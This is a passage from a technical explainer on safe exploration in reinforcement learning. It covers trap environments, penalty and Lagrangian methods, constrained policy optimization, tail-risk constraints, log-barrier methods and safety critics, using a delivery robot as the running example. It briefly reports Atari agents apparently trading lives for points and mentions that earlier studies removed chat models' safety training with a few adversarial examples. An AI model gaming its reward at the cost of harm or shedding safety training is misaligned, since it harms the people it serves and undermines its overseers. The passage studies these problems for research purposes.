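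For slot machines, it's enough to assume that rewards are bounded, because no single pull can then lose more than a fixed amount. In environments with changing states, the agent also needs a way back from bad states. Some analyses assume that the agent returns to the start after each episode. Others assume that the environment is ergodic, so that a way back always exists. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) notes that all the regret analyses in the literature rely on some assumption about which states the agent can reach. It gives the example of Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, who assumed in 2010 that the agent could get from any state to any other within a certain average number of steps.

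If an agent can always recover from a mistake, each mistake can lose it only a limited amount of reward. Suppose a robot earns between 0 and 1 points per step and can always recover from a wrong turn within 50 steps. Each wrong turn then loses it at most about 50 points. If it makes 1,000 wrong turns in a million steps, it loses at most about 50,000 points, or 5% of the most it could have earned. If the number of wrong turns grows more slowly than the number of steps, this share shrinks towards zero. But if one wrong turn leaves the robot stuck in a stairwell at step 100 and nobody retrieves it, it can lose up to 999,900 points from that single mistake.

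*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) gives the requirement a precise form. One agent follows the best policy from the beginning. Another follows any policy at all, including the worst, for t − 1 steps and only then switches to the best one. The environment is *recoverable* if the difference between their expected future values at step t goes to zero as t grows:

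sup_π |E^π*[V*(h_t)] − E^π[V*(h_t)]| → 0.

Here h_t is everything that has happened before step t, π* is the best policy, and V* is the best value achievable from that point on. The supremum over π means the condition must hold even for the worst possible start. A building with an open stairwell fails this condition, because a robot that has already fallen cannot recover by switching to the best policy.

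Some analyses avoid the assumption by defining regret relative to the best policy from the agent's current state, rather than from the beginning. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* describes a measure of this kind, the average loss over the states the agent visits. This measure does not show whether the agent could have avoided a trap, because once the agent is in it, even the best policy does no better. Kosoy warns that algorithms with low regret in this sense for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

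### Agents that try everything

An even more modest goal is *asymptotic optimality*. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the gap between the value of its policy and the best value achievable from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. The weak version only requires the average gap to shrink to zero. Neither version counts reward the agent has already lost, so a robot that has fallen down the stairs can still meet both.

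Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even this low standard leaves no room for caution. Under their assumptions, any given event either happens to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or becomes permanently out of its reach, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer has any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues consider incapacitation a huge loss of ability for an agent in the real world. For example, a delivery robot could make few deliveries if it could never again get near a stairwell, a road or a lift shaft.

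The proof relies on the *No Heaven* assumption that, in the true environment, the agent can't reach a situation where it earns close to the maximum reward forever. It does not assume that the environment ever restarts, as it would in episodic learning. Destruction counts as within reach if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a particular plan for a fixed number of steps would destroy the agent with at least a fixed probability ε.

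The first step is to show that the agent tries everything. Suppose the robot drives at the stairwell ten times and then never again. Imagine a second building that behaves identically until an eleventh attempt, which unlocks the maximum reward forever. The robot never makes that attempt, so it can't tell the buildings apart and acts the same way in both. In the second building it would therefore earn noticeably less than the maximum forever, which contradicts the starting assumption that it is asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies to any number of attempts and any plan, so the agent must repeat every plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring.

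If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts, and that chance approaches zero as the number of attempts grows. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, covering dangerous situations that make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

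The theorem has two practical limits. It doesn't bound the time before the agent is destroyed, which could be very long. It also depends on requiring the agent to do well in *every* computable environment, including implausible ones where falling down the stairs for the eleventh time brings an enormous reward. Engineers can avoid the conclusion by excluding such environments in advance, but they are then relying on prior knowledge rather than trial and error. Cohen and colleagues defend the broad setting because the real world isn't a small, fully visible set of states, and they want results that apply to advanced agents acting in it.

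An agent can also escape by giving up asymptotic optimality. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment by its prior probability and acts to maximise expected reward, may permanently stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a simplified agent of this kind can take a safe action worth 0.5 at every step or try a risky one that gives no reward until some unknown time and a reward of 1 after that. The agent starts with a probability of one half that the risky action never gives a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying it once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, more than the safe action's 0.5. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action never gives a reward. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent keeps taking the safe action.

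Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) finds that AIXI may not explore enough and considers adding an exploratory component. Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable to stop exploring when exploration could be fatal. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and accepted that he might be missing out. His caution worked because he already believed the jump was more likely to hurt him than to make him fly. An agent with a badly chosen prior could be just as confident the jump was safe.

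### Safe exploration as low-regret learning

In the discussion where Aray told the joke about the wall, another commenter questioned whether safe exploration is a separate problem. On this view, a learner with low regret must avoid any catastrophe whose loss would dominate total regret, while still gathering useful information, so researchers only need to design learners with low regret.

Low regret is a good description of the goal, because a learner that achieved it in a building full of open stairwells would have to avoid them. But without further assumptions, no such learner exists. Kosoy's pair of environments shows this, since every algorithm does badly in at least one of the two. Making the loss larger doesn't give the learner any more information. If the penalty for the wrong door is a million points instead of a thousand, the guaranteed loss in the worse world rises from 500 to 500,000.

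Liaw and Plaut show that if situations vary so widely that their average distance from the familiar is infinite, then for some reward function, an agent that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. An agent that tries every option once before comparing them, as standard algorithms for slot machines do, would also commit in the first round.

One could still defend the objection by averaging regret over a prior instead of measuring it in the worst case, but the improvement comes entirely from what the robot knew before it moved. Suppose the robot has good reason to believe, with 99.9% confidence, that the left door is safe. Going left then gives an expected loss of only 0.1% of the achievable reward. The robot still has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe on that first move, and no learning algorithm can reduce it.

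The objection also treats learning as a series of episodes, which suits a robot that someone can return to the top of the stairs after each fall. But an agent that learns in episodes may sacrifice the current one to collect information for later ones. If the agent is driving a car and crashes it, the later trips may never take place.

### What a clean record can establish

Watching the robot for a long time cannot fully answer these arguments, because even thousands of trips without a fall are only limited statistical evidence that it is safe.

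Suppose each trip ends in a fall with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trips without a fall is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record can't exclude with 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

100 clean trips show only that the failure rate is below about 3%, and 1,000 clean trips lower that bound to about 0.3%. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million clean trips. At ten minutes a trip, a single robot would need to run day and night for 57 years.

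The limit of 1 in 100,000 per trip is just as awkward to check. It would take roughly 300,000 trips without a fall, 300 times as many as the 1,000 training trips the limit was meant to protect. If the robot's true risk were exactly at the limit, it would fall three times on average during the test and would have a 95% chance of falling at least once, so the engineers would be far more likely to lose it during the test than during training.

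This bound assumes that the robot follows the same policy on every trip, but a learning robot changes its policy as it goes. If it updates after every trip, each policy has a record of one trip, and one clean trip shows only that the policy's failure rate is below 95%. A long clean record can still put an upper bound on the average risk of the policies the robot has already used, but not on the risk of the next one, which may send the robot down a corridor it has never entered. Trips that repeat the same route under the same conditions are also poor evidence about other routes.

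Near misses happen more often than falls, so they could provide information sooner, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may sometimes detect them. But to estimate the risk of falling from ten near misses, the engineers would also need to know how often a near miss becomes a fall, which requires either a model of the robot or a record of falls.

### Three kinds of assumption

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* groups the ways to avoid the Heaven or Hell problem by what they assume: that errors are recoverable, that the agent has some prior knowledge, or that help is available. Each assumption changes what a learner can achieve by providing something that trial and error lacks.

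The assumption of **recoverable errors** rules out traps, which are states the agent cannot escape. It holds in a simulator, where a robot can fall a million times without lasting damage. In a real building, it may hold for a scuffed wheel but not for a fall onto a person. Researchers who rely on this assumption therefore have to check it for each kind of harm.

In the simplest form of prior knowledge, the agent already has the complete safety rule and only needs to learn the task. In other cases, it starts with a policy known to be safe and explores within the margin between that policy's average harm and the permitted limit. Suppose the known policy causes an average of 15 units of harm per trip, the limit is an average of 25, and no trip can cause more than 100. The agent can then try an untested policy on nearly 12% of trips and stay within the limit, however bad that policy is. But if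 a fall down the stairs counts as 100 units, this permits a fall on nearly 12% of trips. A limit of zero leaves no margin for exploration. Liaw and Plaut point out that methods of this type generally need both a known margin and a cap on the harm from any one step.

Liaw and Plaut instead assume that the agent can always abstain safely and that similar situations have similar rewards. Their algorithm commits only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and only where the evidence so far doesn't show that committing is harmful. The region is larger for longer runs. The algorithm has low average regret when situations are drawn independently from any fixed distribution. However, the agent still makes mistakes inside the region. The algorithm limits how bad they can be, but this excludes catastrophes only if the region is small enough. The regret bound also worsens exponentially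 with the number of features describing a situation, so it is most useful when there are few features.

A more practical starting point is a policy trained on recorded data or in a simulator. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses such policies to guide learning on the real task. It bounds regret over the whole learning period, whereas some earlier methods guaranteed good performance only at the end and allowed arbitrarily poor performance before then. The method clearly outperformed other safe exploration algorithms in both safety and reward on two standard sets of simulated tasks, and the researchers also ran it on physical hardware. However, producing the starting policy may already have involved failures, either in the simulator or while the data was being recorded.

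With help, an agent can learn whether an action is catastrophic without trying it. Kosoy argues that for any task a person can do, the necessary knowledge already exists and the difficulty is getting it into the algorithm. Engineers can write it down as a formal specification, but much of it is complex and partly intuitive, so a person who advises the agent during learning may be a better source. Under suitable assumptions, theorists have proved that an agent can learn from a mentor while asking for help less and less often. Help must also arrive before the dangerous action, so either the agent must recognise when to ask or somebody must be watching. Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system can have its own supervisor, and even when one is on the way, the agent may have to act safely until the supervisor arrives.

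## Penalties and cost limits

The simplest safety method is to subtract a large penalty from the agent's reward whenever it fails, so that it learns from its failures to avoid them. This needs neither a supervisor nor a policy known to be safe, but it assumes that errors are recoverable, since the agent has to survive the failures it learns from. Even when errors are recoverable, the size of the penalty is hard to choose, and what the agent learns often doesn't last.

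Suppose the delivery robot can take a short route along the stairwell or a detour that takes four more moves, at one point each. Its wheels sometimes slip, so it falls on 1% of trips by the short route, and each fall also loses a delivery worth 50 points. The short route has the higher expected return unless the penalty for a fall exceeds 350 points, because 0.01 × (350 + 50) = 4. If the robot fell on only 0.1% of trips, the penalty would have to exceed 3,950 points, so the designers would need to know the risk before setting the penalty.

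Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the general objection that nobody can check before training which penalty corresponds to a given safety requirement. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They add that even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy does not make the policies used earlier in training safe.

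### Why agents forget their failures

A table of Q-values keeps its low entry for a fatal move until the agent tries that move again. Larger problems require a *deep Q-network* (DQN), a neural network that calculates the Q-values from the state. The same weights produce all the values, so training on one part of the building can change the estimates for another. The value for the edge reliably stays low only if the network continues to train on falls.

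As the agent gets better at avoiding falls, its training data contain fewer of them. Lipton and colleagues point out that a large penalty stops working once the old falls drop out of the replay buffer, because the network no longer trains on any transition with that penalty. A bigger buffer only delays this. If the buffer holds the robot's first million moves, including one fall, and the network trains on random batches of 32 transitions, the fall appears about once in 31,000 batches. The robot may then drift back to the edge, fall, and avoid the edge for a while before the cycle repeats.

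Lipton and colleagues built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to demonstrate the problem. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by about 0.01 per turn, with some random noise. The reward each turn equals the position, so it is larger higher up the hill, but the player dies if it goes past either end. A good policy is to move right when the position is below some threshold and left when it is above. The DQN quickly learned to avoid the edges, but with further training it came to always move right. From the middle of the hill, that policy reaches the edge after about 50 turns.

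They saw something similar in Cart-Pole, a standard test in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. A perfect policy never drops the pole, yet the DQN settled into failing at a constant rate.

### Intrinsic fear

Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second neural network with its own permanent record of failures. This *fear model*, F, estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next k moves, where k is the *fear radius*. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last k states into a danger buffer and the episode's earlier states into a safe buffer. If the robot falls after 30 moves and k is 5, the last five squares count as dangerous and the other 25 as safe.

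The algorithm trains F on batches drawn half from each buffer, with 1 as the correct answer for danger states and 0 for safe ones. Catastrophes are rare enough for the danger buffer to keep them all, so they supply half of F's training data however long ago the last one happened. The Q-network then trains towards a reduced target:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − κF(s′)

The *fear factor* κ sets the size of the penalty, and the algorithm raises it gradually from zero at the start of training. The penalty applies before the catastrophe, so the agent can learn to turn back in time.

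F tends to overestimate the danger because each batch draws half its states from the danger buffer and half from the safe buffer. Suppose the danger buffer holds 1,000 states and the safe buffer 100,000, and the robot has crossed a certain square 100 times, once just before a fall. The square makes up about 0.1% of each buffer, so F's output for it is roughly 50%, although a fall followed only 1% of the visits. The overestimate may be useful in a warning, but it means that F's output is not the actual probability of a fall.

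Lipton and colleagues also prove that the penalty reduces average reward only slightly if the best policy rarely enters danger states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in danger states, the agent loses at most κε in average reward. With κ at 0.5 and ε at 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With κ at 40, the value they used in Adventure Seeker, the limit rises to 0.4, so the guarantee is weak unless ε is very small. It is also weak in a building where every route passes the stairwell.

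In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear and a fear radius of 5 stopped dying within 14 runs of the game. In Cart-Pole, some agents with a short radius survived for millions of steps, while others failed often. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. The researchers therefore used a radius of 20, and the agents then did far better than plain DQNs. They also tried training the DQN more often on stored catastrophes without a fear model, but this brought no improvement, so an early warning seems to matter as well as a memory of the failure itself.

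The results on Atari games were mixed. In Asteroids, the agents with intrinsic fear scored higher and lost fewer lives than the DQN. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the DQN scored nothing in several thousand episodes, while the agents with intrinsic fear learned the game. In Seaquest, they scored higher than the DQN but died about as often. Lipton and colleagues suspect that these agents had found a way to trade lives for points, which any agent may do if harm and reward are on the same scale.

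Intrinsic fear protects an agent from repeating its failures but not from the first one, because the danger buffer is empty until the agent fails.

### Forgetting in language-model agents

Later training doesn't always undo safe behaviour. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four language models first for safety and then for helpfulness. The models carried out office-style tasks with simulated tools. One task was to raise a patient's dose of a drug, but the request didn't include the new dose. One model guessed a dose and entered it in the record before safety training, but asked for the correct dose afterwards.

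Plaut measured how much of the safety gain survived with

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only).

A value of 0 means the second stage wiped out the gain, and 1 means it did no damage. The average was 0.84, and individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. When the order was reversed, little helpfulness survived, with averages of 0.11 and 0.04 in two versions of the experiment. Plaut suggests that a model trained for safety may already be close to a local optimum for helpfulness, but has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

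The finding doesn't contradict the older results, because these models learned from a fixed set of paired recorded attempts, one scored higher than the other, rather than by trial and error. A model that became more cautious therefore didn't change its own training data, whereas a DQN that avoids the edge collects fewer and fewer examples of it. Failures affected only simulated tools, and the safety scores were averages on a scale from 0 to 3, which don't show how often a catastrophe would have happened. The experiment also used only one set of tasks and one training method. Plaut notes that earlier studies of chat models removed safety training with a few adversarial examples.

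### A penalty that adjusts itself

The fear factor was 40 in one game and 0.5 in others, and the researchers had to set it by hand. *Lagrangian methods* instead let the designers set a limit on harm and then search for the penalty that enforces it. They turn the constrained Markov decision process, with expected reward J_r, expected cost J_c and limit d, into a single problem:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

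The *multiplier* λ is the price of one unit of cost. The algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and measures the average cost Ĉ. It then adjusts the price,

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)),

where η is a step size, improves the policy for the new price and starts again. If the measured cost is above the limit, the price goes up, and if it is below, the price comes down.

The penalty λ therefore rises only after the agent has caused too much harm. Suppose the delivery robot is allowed one fall per 1,000 trips, each fall has a cost of 1, λ starts at 0 and η is 10,000. The algorithm updates λ after every 1,000 trips, and the robot then picks the better route under the new penalty. On the short route it falls about ten times per 1,000 trips, so each update raises λ by 10,000 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 90. The detour becomes worthwhile once λ exceeds 350, which takes four updates and about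 40 falls.

The robot then stops falling, and because its cost is now below the limit, λ drops by 10 per round. After two rounds λ reaches 340, the short route becomes worth taking again, and the robot falls about ten more times. From then on, it takes the short route in one round out of ten. Its long-run average is exactly one fall per 1,000 trips, as required, but during the short-route rounds it falls at ten times the permitted rate. Starting λ at 1,000 would only delay the falls until λ had dropped for 66 rounds.

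Real algorithms change the policy gradually, and some use a more complex rule for λ that damps the swings. But Tetteh and Fleming note that with neural networks, the method doesn't even guarantee that the final policy keeps its mean cost within the limit.

If the cost limit is zero, the penalty weight λ can never decrease, because measured cost is never negative. Wagner and colleagues found that this makes the result very sensitive to the starting value of λ. A low value may permit unsafe behaviour, while a high one may leave the agent permanently too cautious.

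Ray and colleagues still prefer constraints to penalties, partly because a cost function can carry over from one task to another. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for the next, but a rule against hitting people applies to both. Critics object that designers can get a cost function wrong just as easily as a reward. Ray and colleagues reply that an agent can learn costs from human data in the same way it learns rewards.

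### Limiting the size of each update

*Constrained policy optimization* (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and three co-authors published in 2017, tries to keep the policy within the limit after every update. It looks for the best policy that meets two conditions:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d and D(πₖ, π) ≤ δ.

D is the average KL divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities of the new policy π differ from those of the current policy πₖ. The second condition defines a *trust region* around the current policy. Within it, the algorithm can use data collected with the current policy to predict the new policy's reward and cost reasonably well, so it can reject an update before running it.

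With δ at 0.01, if a policy takes one of two actions 10% of the time in every state, one update can raise that share to just under 15%. But D is an average over the states the agent visits, so if the robot spends only 1% of its time beside the stairwell, one update that changes nothing else could raise the chance of the fatal move there from 10% to about 75%. The cost condition has to prevent this, and it depends on estimates from the few visits to those squares.

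If the algorithm solves its update problem exactly, the cost of the next policy satisfies

J_c(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)².

Here ε_C is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from following the new policy instead of the old one for one step. The bound shows that smaller updates limit the possible damage, but it is usually too loose to help with catastrophes. If a fall has a cost of 1 and the new policy drives over the edge where the old one would have stopped, ε_C can be close to 1. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the bound permits a cost of about 1,400 above the limit, although a trip can't have a cost above 1. To reduce that excess to 0.01, δ would have to be about 5 × 10⁻¹³, and the agent would hardly learn.

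When no policy in the trust region meets the limit, CPO switches to a recovery step that reduces cost as fast as possible and ignores reward. Wagner and colleagues show with a small example that this can leave the agent with a safe policy that earns less than another safe policy would. Suppose a corridor leads to the desk but has a dangerous turning halfway along. The robot could reduce falls by learning to go straight on at the turning or by no longer entering the corridor. In their example, the recovery steps never make the agent more likely to enter.

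### Safety Gym and the cost of training

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing how well algorithms avoid harmful mistakes while they learn. The main test has eighteen environments, and each episode rearranges the obstacles so that an agent can't succeed by memorising one route.

Ray and colleagues recommend measuring the final policy's reward and cost, along with the *cost rate*, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. The cost rate is a form of regret because it includes the costs incurred while the agent was learning. Suppose one agent incurs 10,000 units of cost early in a million steps of training and none afterwards, while another incurs 2,000 units spread evenly throughout. The first has the safer final policy, but its cost rate is 0.01, compared with 0.002 for the second.

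For catastrophes, the total is more informative than the rate. If the first agent trained for another nine million steps without incident, its cost rate would fall to 0.001, but the harm it had caused would be the same.

Ray and colleagues tested two standard policy-based algorithms, TRPO and PPO, with and without a Lagrangian penalty. They also tested CPO, which, unlike the others, is designed to respect the limit at every update. To their surprise, CPO did poorly compared with the Lagrangian methods.

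Later measurements on a successor to these tasks make the choice look less clear. Tetteh and Fleming found that on a task where a simple robot drives to a goal among hazards, TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty had a return of 25.7 and a mean cost of 47, nearly twice the limit of 25. CPO kept its mean cost within the limit but had a return of only 2.9.

### Training towards zero cost

Wagner and colleagues designed SB-TRPO for a cost limit of zero. At each update, the algorithm calculates how far cost could fall within the trust region and requires only a fraction β of that reduction. If the current cost is 10 and the lowest reachable cost is 6, a β of 0.75 requires the next policy to have a cost of at most 7. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the algorithm picks the one with the highest reward. CPO in recovery would require a cost of 6. In the corridor example, SB-TRPO's looser requirement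 leaves the robot free to learn the safe way past the turning.

In an environment with finitely many states, an idealised version of the method provably converges to the lowest achievable cost and to the best reward among policies with that cost. The practical version calculates one step that improves reward and one that reduces cost, then mixes them so that the estimated cost falls by the required amount.

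They compared SB-TRPO with ten other algorithms on seven simulated tasks, with 20 million training steps and five runs per task. All the other algorithms had a cost limit of zero. On two of the tasks, four of the methods gave these results:

| Method | Car Circle: episodes with no violation | Car Circle: reward | Point Goal: episodes with no violation | Point Goal: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99% | 7.5 | 68% | 2.4 |
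| CPO | 99% | 1.0 | 86% | −1.5 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 81% | 13 | 79% | 0.1 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 86% | 8.7 | 47% | 2.8 |

SB-TRPO was clearly the best compromise on Car Circle. On Point Goal, the harder task, CPO and TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty were safer than SB-TRPO but achieved almost nothing. On a third task, in which a one-legged robot hops under a speed limit, SB-TRPO and CPO were both safe in nearly every episode and earned similar rewards.

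SB-TRPO still broke the rules in 32% of its Point Goal episodes at the end of training. Over 20 million steps, or 20,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, a constant 32% violation rate would mean 6,400 episodes with a violation. Wagner and colleagues blame the remaining failures partly on sparse cost signals and noisy gradient estimates, which affect all the methods, and recommend further safeguards when the policy is deployed.

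The other algorithms were also tested with a cost limit of 15 instead of zero. On the easier tasks, the agents used up the extra allowance and became much less safe without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly.

### Learning from the worst episodes

*Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023) controls rare, high-cost episodes by limiting conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean cost of the worst share of episodes. The method keeps the Lagrangian multiplier but raises it when the estimated CVaR, rather than the mean cost, is too high. To estimate CVaR, the agent has to learn the whole distribution of future costs.

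The simpler of Yang's two versions assumes that costs follow a normal distribution, so it needs only their mean and standard deviation. This is easy to implement but can underestimate the danger. Policy B from the comparison of risk measures has a cost of 100 in 1% of episodes and none in the rest. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a CVaR of about 28 at the 1% level, while the true value is 100. The other version learns the quantiles of the cost distribution directly and produces more cautious behaviour. In Yang's experiments, both versions controlled risk better than methods based on the mean.

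*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further into the tail. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model in extreme value theory for amounts above a high threshold, and puts the constraint on an extreme quantile of cost. It also replays the rarest transitions more often, so that the agent learns more from them. The chance that a cost above the threshold exceeds it by more than y is

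(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ determines how slowly the tail thins out. Engineers can then estimate the chance of a cost larger than any they have seen. But the answer depends heavily on ξ. With σ at 20, the chance of exceeding the threshold by more than 100 is about 0.7% if ξ is close to zero and about 8% if ξ is 0.5. A handful of large costs can't settle which is right.

This makes estimates of the tail poorest at the start of learning, when the agent has completed the fewest episodes. If a policy fails on 1% of episodes, there is an 82% chance that the first 20 contain no failure and a 37% chance that the first 100 contain none. Until a failure occurs, an estimate based on the agent's own episodes puts the cost of the worst outcomes far too low. The policy also changes quickly at this stage, so costs recorded even a few updates ago may not reflect its current behaviour.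 In one method that Tetteh and Fleming tested, the multiplier responds to the latest ten episodes, so the worst 10% is a single episode.

Fitting a curve to data on smaller harms doesn't help predict catastrophes if they are a different kind of event. A delivery robot might scuff its wheels thousands of times, but the distribution of scuffs would contain no information about a fall down the stairs.

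Targeting the tail may also fail after long training. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter constraints, two of them based on CVaR, on tasks with many hazards. As they tightened the constraints, the return dropped towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 on the main task, where the limit was 25. On two tasks in which simulated robots run under a speed limit, an ordinary Lagrangian method with a stricter internal limit was enough to control the tail without losing the reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding, whichever method it uses.

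### Keeping every executed policy within the limit

*Log-barrier methods* come closest to safety during learning. They start from a policy that meets the limit and make each further step towards the limit harder than the last. The agent maximises

J_r(π) + τ log(d − J_c(π)),

where the *margin* d − J_c(π) is the distance between expected cost and the limit, and τ is a small positive number. As the margin shrinks towards zero, the logarithm drops towards minus infinity. In the gradient, the push away from the limit has weight τ divided by the margin. With τ at 0.01, this weight is 0.02 at a margin of 0.5 but 2 at a margin of 0.005.

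The push alone doesn't keep the policy within the limit, because one large update could jump over it. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses the step size so that no update uses more than half of the remaining margin. A margin of 0.4 can fall no lower than 0.2 after one update and 0.1 after two. The algorithm can only estimate the margin, so it uses a lower estimate to allow for sampling error.

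Chen and colleagues' method learns from human judgments of the agent's behaviour rather than from numerical rewards. To find out which changes people prefer, it runs slightly altered versions of the current policy, which could be unsafe even if the policy itself is safe. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm runs, including the altered ones, stays within the cost limits. The proof requires a known starting policy that is within the limits by some margin and a known bound on how quickly cost can change as the policy changes. It also assumes that a policy close to one or more limits can always be adjusted to move away from all of them at once.

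Chen and colleagues compared the log-barrier method with a Lagrangian one on a small artificial problem with six states and three constraints, over 2,000 updates and ten runs. The Lagrangian method broke at least one constraint in 66.6% of its updates, or 68.9% when the judgments were noisier, while the log-barrier method broke none. They repeated the comparison on a language model with only eight trainable parameters, using simulated judgments. In that test, 43.5% of the Lagrangian policies exceeded the limit, and no log-barrier policies did. The more cautious updates reduced performance somewhat. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74 with the log-barrier method and to 2.94 with the Lagrangian method.

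The guarantee requires a lot of data. Halving the error in the final reward takes about 64 times as many trial runs when high accuracy is the goal, and about 256 times as many human judgments. Even the six-state problem took more than six million trial runs per training run in the less noisy setting.

A limit on expected cost also permits catastrophes. A delivery robot that almost never leaves the mail room would satisfy a limit of one fall per 100 trips, so its designers could start training with that policy without knowing about the stairwell. But the robot would still discover the stairwell by falling into it, and over six million trips the limit allows 60,000 falls. The designers cannot set the limit to zero, because no policy would then have the positive margin needed for the logarithm.

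## Learned predictors of failure

A *safety critic* checks each move before the delivery robot makes it, whereas penalties and cost limits act on the policy as a whole. The critic is a learned function, Q_C(s, a), that estimates the probability of a future failure if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. If the estimate is above a threshold, the agent picks a different action. The critic has to learn from failures, so it can't prevent the first one by itself, but each recorded failure can improve its estimates for many later moves.

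### How a critic learns and vetoes

The critic needs only one bit of safety information per state: c is 1 if the agent has failed and 0 otherwise. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train it much as Q-learning trains ordinary Q-values, by moving each estimate towards a target:

target for Q_C(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ Q_C(s′, a′)

Here c is the bit for state s, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. The target is 1 in a failed state. In any other state it is the discounted estimate for s′ and a′, so the effect of a failure spreads backwards through the estimates one step at a time.

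Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot stands beside the stairwell. Driving east over the edge has a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the policy drives east from that square a quarter of the time and its other moves there are harmless, then moving *onto* the square has a value of 0.9 × ¼ × 0.9, or about 0.2. If the policy later stops driving east there, the correct value of moving onto the square drops to zero, even though the building hasn't changed, because a critic's estimates are for a particular policy.

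The fear model of Lipton and colleagues has a fixed radius and gives no warning outside it. A critic has no such cut-off, but discounting lowers its estimate of risk when the failure is many steps away. The speeding car from the earlier example crashes about 14 decisions after its last chance to brake. The crash is already certain at that moment, but a perfect critic would rate the risk as only 0.23 with a discount factor of 0.9, and as 0.87 with a factor of 0.99. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, found that a higher discount factor gives earlier warning near obstacles, but that one set too high spreads the estimated risk so widely that safe and unsafe states become hard to tell apart.

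Srinivasan and colleagues set the probability of every action above the risk threshold to zero, then scale up the remaining probabilities so they sum to one. For example, if the policy gives a fatal action a probability of 10% and three other actions 30% each, vetoing the fatal action raises the others to a third each. If every action is above the threshold, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

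### One cycle of Conservative Safety Critics

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses a critic to limit failures throughout training. The agent starts without a safe policy, a model or a list of hazards, and learns about danger only from a binary signal that indicates whether it has failed.

The cycle begins with a batch of episodes. Before each move, the agent samples an action from its policy and the critic rates it. If the rating is above the threshold, the agent samples again. If 100 samples in a row are rated above the threshold, the agent takes the one with the lowest rating. An episode ends at the first failure, and the algorithm records the share of episodes in the batch that failed.

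The algorithm then updates the critic so that it deliberately overestimates risk. A critic trained on little data will be wrong in both directions, and an underestimate is the more dangerous error. The training loss is therefore

α × (average Q_C of recorded actions − average Q_C of the policy's actions) + ½ × (squared error against the target).

Minimising the first term raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy favours and lowers it for actions already in the replay buffer. For a critic that is a simple table, the minimum is easy to work out:

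Q_C(s, a) = target + α (π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1),

where π is the probability that the policy takes the action and β is its share of the recorded moves from that state. Bharadhwaj and colleagues set α at 0.5. If the robot drove east on 20% of its recorded visits to a square and the current policy drives east 30% of the time, the critic adds 0.25 to the estimated risk of driving east. This is sensible, because the policy is moving towards an action with relatively little data behind it.

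However, the formula overestimates risk only on average over the policy's actions. If the shares were reversed, with the action making up 30% of the record and 20% of the policy's choices, the critic would subtract 0.17 from its risk estimate. A veto applies to one action at a time, so it can still allow a dangerous action that the policy rarely proposes.

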